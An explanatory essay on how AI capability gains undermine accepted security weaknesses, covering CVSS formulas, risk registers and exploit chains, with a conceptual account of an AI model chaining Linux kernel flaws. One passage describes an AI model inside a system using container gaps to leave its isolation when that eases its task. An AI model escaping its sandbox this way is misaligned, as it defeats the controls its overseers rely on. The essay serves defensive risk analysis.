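# How Capability Gains Turn Tolerated Minor Weaknesses into Critical Failures

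## Weaknesses, severity ratings and accepted risk

Security staff generally rate the flaws they find in software, repair the ones that look dangerous and put off the rest, sometimes for good. Each rating is partly a guess about what attackers can do. When attackers gain new abilities, as they have with artificial intelligence (AI), a flaw that was correctly rated minor can become serious even though the software hasn't changed.

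In September 2024, an automated testing tool called syzbot found such a flaw in Linux, an operating system common on servers. The flaw let an ordinary program read one byte (about one character) of memory that the kernel, the core of the operating system, had already released. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that reading memory cannot by itself give anyone more control over a machine. A busy team that looked only at what the flaw did could reasonably have put off the repair, although Red Hat's *CVE-2024-47711* lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. In April 2026, the same researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, reported that their model Claude Mythos Preview had combined this flaw with a second one to gain complete control of the machine.

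### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits

A *weakness* is any flaw or gap in a system or its safeguards, whether or not anyone can yet use it. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues common coding mistakes, similarly defines it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security. According to *Vulnerabilities*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its use must harm confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (the service stops). An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability.

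A bug in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, shows the difference between a weakness, a vulnerability and an exploit. In 2003 the code that introduced a new video format used the value −1 to mark empty entries in a table. This was a weakness, but it did no harm at the time. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code and a specially built video could make the program write outside its proper memory and crash. Mythos Preview found the vulnerability sixteen years later, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit, meaning one that does more than crash the program.

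Once a vulnerability is public, it normally gets a *CVE identifier* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes this as a unique code for one specific vulnerability, so that different people can be sure they are discussing the same thing. The byte leak is CVE-2024-47711. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An *N-day* is a public vulnerability with a fix that many machines still lack. The byte leak was an N-day by the time the model exploited it. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw.

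Risk managers often use "vulnerability" more loosely. NIST's guidance on risk registers, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), applies it to a person open to malicious persuasion and even to a flammable wooden building. "Weakness" is the safer word in these cases.

### From severity to risk

*Severity* is a rating of how bad a weakness is. The usual scale for vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or above critical. People often prioritize repairs by this score alone, against the advice of the body that maintains the scale. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), available from CISO2CISO, says that the base score covers only a vulnerability's intrinsic features and does not measure risk on its own.

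Risk needs two further quantities. *Likelihood* is the probability that a particular harmful event will happen within some period. *Impact* is what the event would cost the organisation in question. Severity and impact are easy to confuse, but severity describes the flaw, while impact depends on where the flaw sits. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a server that handles payroll: its failure just before payday hurts far more than its failure just after. They call the combination of the two quantities exposure:

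exposure = likelihood × impact

A *risk register* lists an organisation's known risks, with these estimates, a decision and a responsible person for each. The sample register in the NIST guidance includes the theft of a PC from a reception area. Its likelihood is 0.75 and its impact 0.1, so the exposure is 7.5 per cent, which counts as low. The imaginary organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing. Ransomware that locks up the financial systems scores 0.9 on both scales, and the organisation spends $3.7 million to address that risk.

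An entry for the byte leak, with the same fields and invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 6 |
| Priority | 6 |
| Risk description | A user with an ordinary account on the shared server uses the one-byte memory leak as a step towards full control, and customer data is lost |
| Category | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | 0.05 |
| Impact | 0.8 |
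| Exposure | 4% (low) |
| Response type | Accept |
| Response cost | $0 |
| Response description | None beyond monitoring |
| Risk owner | Head of server operations |
| Status | Open |
| Last assessment | 12 January 2026 |
| Next assessment | 12 January 2027 |
| Assumptions | None recorded |

The last three rows are not part of the NIST template itself. Quinn and colleagues put dates and assumptions in a separate "risk detail record", which an organisation may keep as a supplement. Someone who reads only the register therefore sees the number 0.05 without the reason for it.

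### Why organisations accept weaknesses

The NIST guidance offers four responses to a risk: accept it, transfer part of the cost to someone else (such as an insurer), mitigate it, or avoid it. Acceptance is proper when the exposure falls within the organisation's tolerance, and it requires only monitoring. A *risk acceptance* is a recorded decision to leave a known weakness unfixed, with a named person answerable for it. Many other weaknesses stay in place with no such decision. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to set a minimum exposure for the risk register, and risks below it may never be recorded there.

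Organisations have little choice but to leave some flaws unrepaired. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, an older study, found that a typical organisation of any size can repair only about one in ten of its vulnerabilities. The shortfall extends to flaws that criminals already use, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists in a catalogue. Verizon's 2026 breach report, as summarised by CyberScoop, found that more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired 26 per cent of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so defenders were already behind when it began.

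SecurityWeek reports that submissions to the CVE system rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST analyses these vulnerabilities for public use in its national database, but since 15 April 2026 it has queued only priority cases for detailed analysis. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

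More staff would not remove the problem, because repairs carry risks too. Some security teams now aim to install a repair within two hours of a vulnerability's publication. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the internet infrastructure company's account of its trials with Mythos Preview, argues that a team whose regression tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them. Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything else, and the faults missed by skipping them tend to be worse than the original bug. Cloudflare also let the model write repairs, and a few of them fixed the bug but quietly broke other code.

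### The capability assumption

An analyst who enters 0.05 in the likelihood column has to picture an attacker. Quinn and colleagues recommend looking at earlier incidents and at what has happened to similar organisations. This is sensible, and hard to improve on when attackers change slowly. But all of that evidence comes from past attackers, so an analyst who relies on it assumes, without deciding to, that future attackers will have the same skill and pace. This is a *capability assumption*, which is something people take for granted about the skill, speed, cost or scale of an attacker or a model when they accept a risk.

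Some decisions to accept a risk depend more than others on a successful attack being unlikely. Losing the stolen PC would hardly matter, so a more skilled thief would make little difference to that decision. The byte leak is acceptable only because a successful attack seems improbable.

It helps to break capability into four parts, since they can rise separately and each supports a different excuse for leaving a weakness alone.

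*Skill* is what an attacker can do at all, and people make an assumption about it when they think only an expert could exploit a given flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The gain was uneven, though. The model also found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them.

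*Speed* matters when the plan is to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The model took hours to write some exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. *Cost* matters when a flaw is tolerated because exploiting it seems too expensive to be worthwhile. The model needed half a day and less than $1,000 to produce a working exploit for a different Linux flaw, one that lets an attacker change single bits of memory.

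*Scale* is how many targets an attacker can work on at once. As it grows, defenders can rely less on a weakness going unnoticed. Anthropic routinely tests its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Human reviewers faced with that much code skip files they assume somebody else has checked.

Regular reviews of a risk register can keep up with rising capability if it rises slowly compared with the reviews. A *capability jump* is a rise that is large for the time between reviews. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In April, the researchers reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 when they repeated the experiment. The invented entry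 for the byte leak, accepted in January, would not have been reviewed until the following January.

The flaws need not be new. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Other advanced models found a fair number of the same bugs but usually only described them. Mythos Preview could combine low-severity bugs, the kind that sit unseen in a backlog, into one serious exploit.

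### Attackers outside and models inside

Two parties can make such a jump. The first is an outside attacker who uses AI. Although this attacker must gain access to the system, the defender cannot measure the attacker's abilities directly and may learn of a jump only from an attack or from someone else's research.

An AI model that works inside the system has access granted by the organisation. It may hold passwords, run programs or change code. The weaknesses that matter are permissions broader than the task requires, gaps in the model's isolation, and monitoring that misses certain actions. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview in a container, a sealed-off software environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems. A small hole in such a container matters little while the model inside cannot find it or use it. A more capable model may do both, even without hostile intent,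 if leaving the container makes its task easier. The organisation's one advantage in this case is that it chooses when to install the new model and can test it first.

AI developers may explain why they accept a risk in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases often include an *inability argument*, which holds that the model cannot do the harm in question. This is also an assumption about capability, but it has the advantage of being written down.

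Suppose the server team reviews the byte leak after a capability jump and raises its likelihood from 0.05 to 0.5. The exposure rises from 4 to 40 per cent. In NIST's sample register, the entry would climb from sixth place to third, behind only the ransomware and a lost portable workstation full of designs. The correction is easy because the entry describes the takeover of a server, so its impact estimate is already high. If the entry had described only the leak, its impact estimate would have been small, and the team would have needed to change that number. The team could instead derive both estimates from the severity score and wait for its maintainer to raise it, which would change the rating for every organisation at once. After a capability jump, an organisation therefore has to decide which accepted weaknesses change rank in its register and which number should record the change.

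## What a CVSS score assumes about the attacker

An organisation that relies on others to re-rate old flaws needs to know whether a jump in attackers' capability can change a severity score. A fixed formula calculates a CVSS score from analysts' answers to a short list of multiple-choice questions about the flaw. None of the questions is about attackers' skill, but analysts must still judge what an attacker can achieve to answer the questions about harm. Those answers affect the score much more than the answer about difficulty does.

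FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns CVSS. The public record of the one-byte Linux leak uses version 3.1. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, which calculates scores differently and has fuller instructions about the attacker analysts should imagine.

### The version 3.1 formula

An analyst who uses version 3.1 picks a value for each of eight *metrics*. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* attaches a number, or weight, to nearly every value:

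| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether conditions outside the attacker's control stand in the way | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
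| User interaction | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into a separately protected component | Unchanged or changed (no weight) |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The chosen values together make up a *vector*. In NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the byte leak's vector describes an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine: local access, low complexity, low privileges and no user interaction. Scope is unchanged, and all three kinds of harm are high.

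NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* turn such a vector into a number. One half of the calculation concerns how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

For the byte leak, this is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835. Because the weights multiply, each obstacle removes a fraction of the points left after the others, so the same obstacle takes more points from a remotely exploitable flaw than from a local one.

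The other half concerns harm:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

impact = 6.42 × combined harm

The first expression has the same form as the formula for the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, although its weights are not probabilities. The first high rating adds the most to the combined harm, which is 0.56 with one high rating, 0.81 with two and 0.91 with three. The byte leak has three high ratings, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873.

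The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. For the byte leak, 1.835 + 5.873 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-47711* (2024), a copy of the NVD record, lists exploitability as 1.8 and impact as 5.9. A flaw with no impact scores zero, however easy it is to reach.

A changed scope brings in a stranger expression:

impact = 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵

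The formula then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. This version of the formula does not apply to the byte leak, but constants like these are the reason for much of the criticism of CVSS.

Analysts can also calculate a *temporal* score, which adjusts the base score for conditions that change over time. It multiplies the base score by weights for the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. If an exploit exists only in theory, the multiplier is 0.91, which lowers a base score of 7.8 to 7.1. The difference between no exploit and a reliable one therefore changes this score by less than a point, even though FIRST designed this part of version 3.1 to reflect such changes.

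### The attacker in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts its metrics into four groups. The *base* group has eleven metrics and describes the flaw itself. It replaces the earlier scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. The *threat* group has a single metric, exploit maturity, which records whether exploit code or attacks exist. The *environmental* group lets an organisation record how much it depends on the affected system and override base values that do not fit its set-up. The *supplemental* group adds information, such as whether an attack could injure people, but never changes the score.

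FIRST describes base metrics as "constant over time and across user environments". Attackers vary, so the rules have to keep those differences out of the base score, largely by having analysts assume a very well-prepared attacker. Analysts must assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly, and they need not consider how anybody found it. They also assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its general configuration and default defences. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 had already told analysts to assume this knowledge of the target.

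The complexity rule follows the same approach. An attack that works every time counts as low complexity, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". Complexity is high only if success depends on bypassing a protection or obtaining a secret specific to the target. FIRST's examples of such protections include address randomisation, which places a program's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. The metric does not account for how long an attack takes or how many attempts it needs.

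Some capability gains require no correction to the base score, because FIRST already assumes the worst about the attacker. Mythos Preview's ability to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD does not raise that flaw's score, because analysts score a flaw as if the attacker already knows about it. Nor does the score change when attackers work faster or more cheaply, since analysts were never supposed to lower it because an attack was slow or expensive. An organisation that leaves a flaw unfixed because exploiting it would take an expert three weeks is relying on its own estimate of likelihood, and the CVSS score is not evidence for that estimate.

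The exception is a new base metric called attack requirements. It covers conditions that arise from how a system happens to run, rather than protections that somebody installed. FIRST's main example is a race condition, in which an attack succeeds only if two operations happen in a particular order, often within a very short time. An attacker may have to try many times. A race condition lowers the score, although automation makes repetition easy. Patience therefore matters in this metric, even though FIRST excludes it from attack complexity.

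The score also reflects scale indirectly. FIRST rates remote flaws higher because more people can attack over a network than can touch a device. This accounts for the number of attackers but not for what each of them can do. Version 4.0 does include a metric, *automatable*, for whether an attacker can automate every step from reconnaissance to exploitation across many targets. A model that can adapt an exploit to each new machine might change this value from no to yes for many flaws. But FIRST put the metric in the supplemental group, which doesn't affect the score.

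### Where capability enters the score

The impact metrics reintroduce assumptions about attacker skill. FIRST tells analysts to limit impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are "confident an attacker is able to achieve". This limit is sensible because someone could imagine almost any memory error leading to disaster. But an analyst's confidence depends on what attackers have shown they can do and how much the analyst knows about it.

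A CVSS rating for loss of confidentiality can depend on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. The loss is low if the attacker obtains some restricted information but cannot control what it is, or if the amount is limited. It is high if everything leaks, or if the leaked part causes direct and serious harm, as an administrator's password would. A bug that leaks one byte is on its face a low loss, but the same bug is a high loss if an attacker can choose which byte to read and repeat the attack at will.

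Within days, analysts published different scores for the byte leak. Linux developers published the flaw on 21 October 2024. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-47711* shows a score of 5.5 the next day, with Red Hat's label "Moderate". The history does not list the source of the 5.5, but the timing suggests it was Red Hat. Its vector recorded no loss of confidentiality or integrity and a high loss of availability, as if the flaw could only crash the machine. On 24 October, the score changed to 7.8, with a high loss of all three. Red Hat now lists 7.8 too, alongside the same score from the NVD and the CVE Program, but still calls the values preliminary.

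None of these vectors describes a leak of one byte. The records don't explain the 7.8, but the type of bug suggests a reason. The flaw is a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Red Hat's page lists the usual consequences of such bugs, from leaked data and crashes to running an attacker's own code. An analyst who scores the worst this type of bug can do will arrive at 7.8 without considering what this particular one allows. On the day of publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had classed the flaw's technical impact as only partial under a separate scheme.

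The table below holds exploitability at 1.835 and changes only the judgement of harm. The last column repeats each calculation with high attack complexity, which lowers exploitability to 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.048.

| Reading of the byte leak | Confidentiality / integrity / availability | Impact | Score, low complexity | Score, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small, uncontrolled leak (author's calculation) | Low / none / none | 1.412 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
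| A leak the attacker can direct and repeat (author's calculation) | High / none / none | 3.595 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| A crash (score of 22 October 2024) | None / none / high | 3.595 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Complete compromise (score of 24 October 2024) | High / high / high | 5.873 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

In the top row, for example, 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412, and 1.412 + 1.835 = 3.247, which rounds up to 3.3. The choice of reading moves the score by 4.5 points, from low to high severity, while the choice of complexity moves it by 0.8 points and at most one band.

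Difficulty matters more for a remote flaw, but still not much. A remote flaw that needs no account and no help from a user, and that gives complete control, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Adding an impact of 5.873 gives 9.760, which rounds to 9.8. If the attacker must first overcome a serious obstacle, exploitability falls to 2.221 and the score to 8.1. This drop takes the flaw out of the critical band, but it is much smaller than the gap between the readings of the byte leak.

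The weights explain why. High complexity cuts exploitability by 43 per cent, but exploitability contributes at most 3.9 points in this form of the formula, while impact can contribute 5.9. A local flaw that requires an account loses more than half of its exploitability score before complexity is counted.

This limits how wrong the formula can be about difficulty. Suppose AI models became so good at getting round address randomisation that high complexity no longer meant anything. Replacing every "high" with "low" would add 0.8 points to a flaw like the byte leak and about 1.7 to the remote one. A wrong guess about impact does more damage. Anthropic's researchers report that Mythos Preview did extend the one-byte read to any part of the kernel's memory. An analyst who had scored the leak literally would then have to move it from the first row of the table to the second, from 3.3 to 5.5, with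 no change to the software. (The full takeover needed a second flaw, and how to score flaws in combination is a separate problem.)

Someone who believes base metrics stay constant could argue that the correct score was always 5.5, because the leak always allowed this, and that 3.3 was a mistake. That is true of some flaws. The Linux flaw that lets an attacker change single bits of memory was first publicly reported as only a read error, because the tool that detected it reports only the first improper access. The same code then wrote to the wrong place, which anyone who read a few lines further could have seen.

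The byte leak is harder to explain in this way. To score it correctly in 2024, an analyst would have needed to work out how to turn one uncontrolled byte into a general way to read memory, and to be confident that an attacker could do the same. A specialist in kernel exploits might have managed this. An analyst with a queue of other flaws to score would more likely have chosen "low", and FIRST's instruction to count only outcomes one is confident about would have supported that choice. The score is constant only in the sense that everyone can see what it should have been once somebody has built the exploit.

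In CVSS version 4.0, exploit maturity is the only scored metric that FIRST expects to change as attackers change. Its values are *attacked*, *proof-of-concept* and *unreported*. If nobody fills it in, the calculation treats the flaw as attacked, so threat information can lower the score but cannot raise it above this default.

AI models make the definitions hard to apply. FIRST's 2023 definition counts a flaw as "attacked" if attacks have occurred or if a public or private tool, such as an exploit toolkit, simplifies attempts to exploit it. A general-purpose model that writes exploits on request arguably fits that description, but the definition does not settle the question. If such a model counts, analysts can hardly ever choose "unreported" for a flaw the model can exploit, and the metric loses most of its use. If it does not count, an organisation may lower a score because no exploit is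 public, even though an attacker could have a private one by the next morning.

### Criticism of the formula

The best-known objections to how CVSS calculates a score come from *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both papers argue that FIRST never justified the formula. Their main complaint is that it treats the ordered categories "none", "low" and "high" as quantities. An analyst can say that high is worse than low, but has no grounds for saying that the step from low to high is 1.5 times the step from none to low, as the weights of 0, 0.22 and 0.56 imply. Once the formula has multiplied and added such numbers, a difference of 0.8 points has no clear meaning. Howland's *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* makes a similar case, and the lack of any published justification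 for the formula is one of its main criticisms.

The objection applies directly to the byte leak. The arithmetic above shows that difficulty changes the score little, but does not explain why. The ratio between 0.44 and 0.77 is in effect an estimate of how much a protection hampers attackers. Any evidence for that estimate would have been about attackers at the time it was made.

NIST later tested the formula, and the results partly answer the critics. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (NIST IR 8409, 2022), Mell, Spring and colleagues compared the version 3 equation with the opinions of the experts who maintain it. They collected the experts' judgements of how severe different vectors are, built scoring systems that agreed with those judgements as closely as possible, and measured how far the official scores were from the results. The mean difference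 was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, both within FIRST's own tolerance of 0.5. Despite its odd-looking fifteenth power, the equation gives roughly the scores that its maintainers would give.

That result is useful but narrow, because the experts whose opinions served as the standard were the people responsible for CVSS. The test measures how closely the formula matches their views, not whether those views are out of date. If the experts underrated what a skilled attacker can do with a small leak, the formula would underrate it too.

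For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the old equation with scores based on expert rankings. It sorted the about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used their answers to rank all 270. The experts also set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical so that the new scores would stay roughly compatible with the old. A lookup table now gives each group a score, which applies to the most severe combinations in the group. The others score slightly lower, in proportion to how much less severe they are.

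This deals with much of the complaint about arithmetic, since experts can rank things without knowing the distances between them. It also makes the treatment of difficulty easy to see. The 270 groups come from multiplying the number of levels in each part of the vector:

3 (access) × 2 (difficulty) × 5 (harm to the vulnerable system) × 3 (harm to other systems) × 3 (exploit maturity) = 270

Difficulty has the fewest levels, since a flaw presents either no obstacle or at least one. A flaw that requires an attacker to both defeat address randomisation and win a race therefore gets the same level as a flaw that requires only one of these. The ordering also reflects how much experts thought an obstacle mattered in about 2023, and FIRST would have to ask them again to revise it after a capability jump.

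### Disagreement between analysts

Even a sound formula can produce unreliable scores if people fill it in differently. In 2018, Spring and colleagues cited a survey in which more than half of respondents could not consistently score within four points of the right answer, a gap large enough to move a flaw's rating from medium to critical.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested consistency more directly by asking 196 CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The users disagreed over particular metrics even for some of the most widespread types. When 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68 per cent gave a different severity rating. This is more troubling than the disagreement between users, because differences in training or employer cannot explain it. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems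 and still found it useful, which is a fair position for anyone who has to sort thousands of flaws.

Official bodies disagree as well. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) compares NIST's ratings of 40 Linux flaws with those of the Linux kernel project. The project started providing scores only recently. Nossum (2024) noted in a proposed guide for Linux distributors that its security team did not assess severity at the time. NIST and the project agreed on 274 of 320 metric values, or 85.6 per cent, but they agreed on every value for only 17 of the 40 flaws, and a single different value can change a score.

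Only two of the 46 disagreements concerned attack complexity. Twenty-two concerned access: the kernel project thought an attacker could strike over a network without an account, while NIST thought the attacker needed local access and an account. Another 21 concerned loss of confidentiality or integrity, and one concerned scope. The kernel project chose the more severe value in every case.

For seven of the flaws, the kernel project and NIST disagreed only about whether an attacker could do more than crash the machine. The kernel project rated all three kinds of harm high, which gives a score of 7.8. NIST rated only availability high, which gives 5.5. The same two vectors appeared for the byte leak in October 2024, but that time NIST's database carried the higher score. Choosing between "crashes" and "gives complete control" requires an assumption about what the attacker can do. Experienced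 analysts disagree on that assumption, and neither side consistently gives the higher score.

Attack complexity causes few disputes in the Linux comparison, perhaps because analysts settle it with something close to a checklist. Agreement was 71.3 per cent in a similar comparison with the software company JetBrains. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) reports that one complexity rating there was changed from high to low because the analyst had identified no race condition, no secret that the attacker would need and no need to intercept traffic. That reasoning doesn't require an estimate of how hard the attack would be.

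Some people who work on Linux have found that they learn very little from the scores. *Linux CVE workgroup* (2025), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, says CVSS "fails to properly describe a kernel vulnerability" and proposes a short template for recording facts such as the class of bug, whether it corrupts memory and what an attacker gains. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026), writing as a kernel engineer at a company that distributes Linux, finds "a very low signal-to-noise ratio" in the scores. His example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that proved serious in practice and had the same score as the byte leak, 7.8.

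The shared score illustrates Alsawaf's point well, though it does not show that 7.8 was wrong for either flaw. Local Linux flaws that an analyst believes could give an ordinary user full control usually get the same vector, and so the same score. The score does not record how confident the analyst is in that belief, which might rest on anything from a proven exploit to a guess based on the type of bug.

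### FIRST's answer to the critics

FIRST responds, as in the user guide at CISO2CISO, that people ask too much of a score that measures severity, not risk. It wants organisations to add the threat and environmental metrics themselves and label the result to show which groups of metrics it uses (CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BTE for all three). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* "strongly recommends" this and sets out stages for reaching it. In its 2026 vulnerability forecast, FIRST (2026) again advises defenders to concentrate on the flaws that most threaten their own environment, not only on those with the highest scores.

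This is a fair reply to people who sort their repairs by base score, but the organisations that use the scores have to do the extra work. NIST supplies only base metrics in its database, so the score most readers find there includes no threat information.

The reply also does not solve the impact problem. An organisation that follows FIRST's advice will update exploit maturity as exploits appear. After a capability jump, these updates can restore points the organisation had deducted earlier. It can also override the impact ratings, but FIRST intends those overrides for differences in local configuration, such as a service that runs with fewer privileges than usual. If the original analyst misjudged what an attacker could do with the flaw, the error is in the base score, and someone has to rate the harm again because adding threat data does not correct it.

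Re-rating the byte leak after Anthropic reported the exploit in April 2026 would not have raised its base score, because all three kinds of harm had been rated at their highest value since October 2024. The score was still 7.8 when the NVD record last changed, in August 2026.

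## How minor flaws combine into a serious attack

An attacker often can't take over a well-defended machine with one flaw and needs a *chain* of several, each providing the access or information required to exploit the next. A team that rates its flaws one at a time can rate each one correctly and still miss the chain. A rise in attacker skill also increases the success rate of chains more sharply than that of single flaws, because the attacker has to succeed at every link.

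### What each flaw contributes

An operating system's kernel keeps a record of what each user may do, and an attacker who could rewrite that record would control the machine. An attacker with a flaw that lets an ordinary user write to kernel memory would also need to find the record, because address randomisation hides its location. Carlini and colleagues therefore call such a write "blind".

An attacker who can only read memory can find the record but not change it. An attacker with both flaws can use the read flaw to find the record and the write flaw to alter it. Each flaw looks minor to an analyst who assumes that attackers lack the other.

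The chain built on the one-byte Linux leak worked in much the same way. The second flaw, in the part of Linux that decides which network packet to send next, made the kernel follow an address stored in memory it had already released, where an attacker could substitute a different address. This was little use without a good address to supply. Mythos Preview used the leak, one byte at a time, to locate the kernel and some memory under the attacker's control. It then used the second flaw to make the kernel act on forged data in that memory and grant full control. Most of the work went into the leak, partly because hardened kernels stop programs from copying out certain sensitive data. The model got what it needed from areas this protection does not cover. The attack took less than a day to develop and cost less than $2,000.

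Errors can combine like this even inside a single vulnerability. In the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, the network code failed to check one end of a range of numbers received from another computer, which was normally harmless. A separate error in the same code could crash the machine, but only if one number was both below a limit and above a higher one, which seems impossible. But the missing check let an attacker send a number so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed and both conditions appeared true. A reviewer who found only one of these errors would have had a good reason to leave it.

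*ChainAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how flaws connect in 386 attack chains against web applications, drawn from 7,251 published exploits. It describes each flaw by its *precondition*, which is what the attacker must already have, and its *capability*, which is what the flaw then provides. Two flaws connect when the capability of one meets the precondition of the other. Among 422 connections between vulnerabilities, 45 per cent passed on credentials such as passwords. "Only an administrator can reach it" is a natural reason to accept a flaw, but it stops being a good reason if another accepted flaw leaks an administrator's password.

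In 49 of the attack chains, one link was an ordinary feature. For example, FreePBX, a telephone system, had a flaw that let outsiders add entries to its database. Its task scheduler regularly runs commands from that database, so the attacker only had to add a command and wait. Because the scheduler worked as intended, no list of vulnerabilities would include it.

### FIRST's rule for scoring a chain

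A CVSS score for a single flaw deliberately leaves out the next step in an attack. FIRST (2019) gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who asks. This flaw scores 7.5, for loss of confidentiality alone, because the analyst does not know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If the attacker already has an account on the machine, they can log out and log back in as the administrator. The impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are then all high, and the score is 7.8.

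For chains, FIRST allows analysts to combine the least restrictive exploitability ratings with the worst impact ratings. Its example has two flaws. Flaw A gives complete control but requires an account on the machine. Flaw B lets a remote stranger run code with limited effects, provided that a user does something such as opening a file. FIRST lists only the ratings, and the version 3.1 formula gives these scores:

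| | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.835 | 5.873 | 7.8 |
| B alone | 2.835 | 3.373 | 6.3 |
| B, then A | 2.835 (from B) | 5.873 (from A) | 8.8 |

An attacker who exploits B can run code as a local user, which is the access that A requires. The chain is therefore as easy to start as B and as harmful as A.

On a literal reading, the byte leak alone scores 3.3. If both flaws in the chain require only an ordinary account, the rule gives them a combined score of 1.835 + 5.873, rounded up to 7.8, which is the score the leak has had by itself since October 2024. The exploit also needs a network permission that is disabled on most hardened machines, but this would not necessarily lower the score, because FIRST tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that an attack requires.

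The rule does not account for the number of flaws in a chain. It also applies only to chains that someone has already found, because FIRST leaves analysts to decide which flaws belong together. FIRST describes the method as guidance, not a formal metric. After a capability jump, attackers may complete chains that no analyst has thought to score.

### Attack graphs

An *attack graph* maps the routes an attacker could take through a system. Each point is something the attacker has, such as an ordinary account, and each arrow is a flaw or feature that leads from one point to another. Analysts can use the graph to score whole paths from an entry point to a goal. A low-rated flaw that completes a path to the payroll server may deserve attention before a high-rated flaw that doesn't lead to anything valuable.

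Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, point out that attack graphs require details of a system's configuration that designers often lack until late in development. They use a related method, the attack–defence tree, to analyse a medical assistant built on a language model. They rate a set of steps as exploitable as its easiest step if the attacker needs only one of them, and as its hardest if the attacker needs them all. They count harm once, at the attacker's goal, because counting it at every step would exaggerate the damage.

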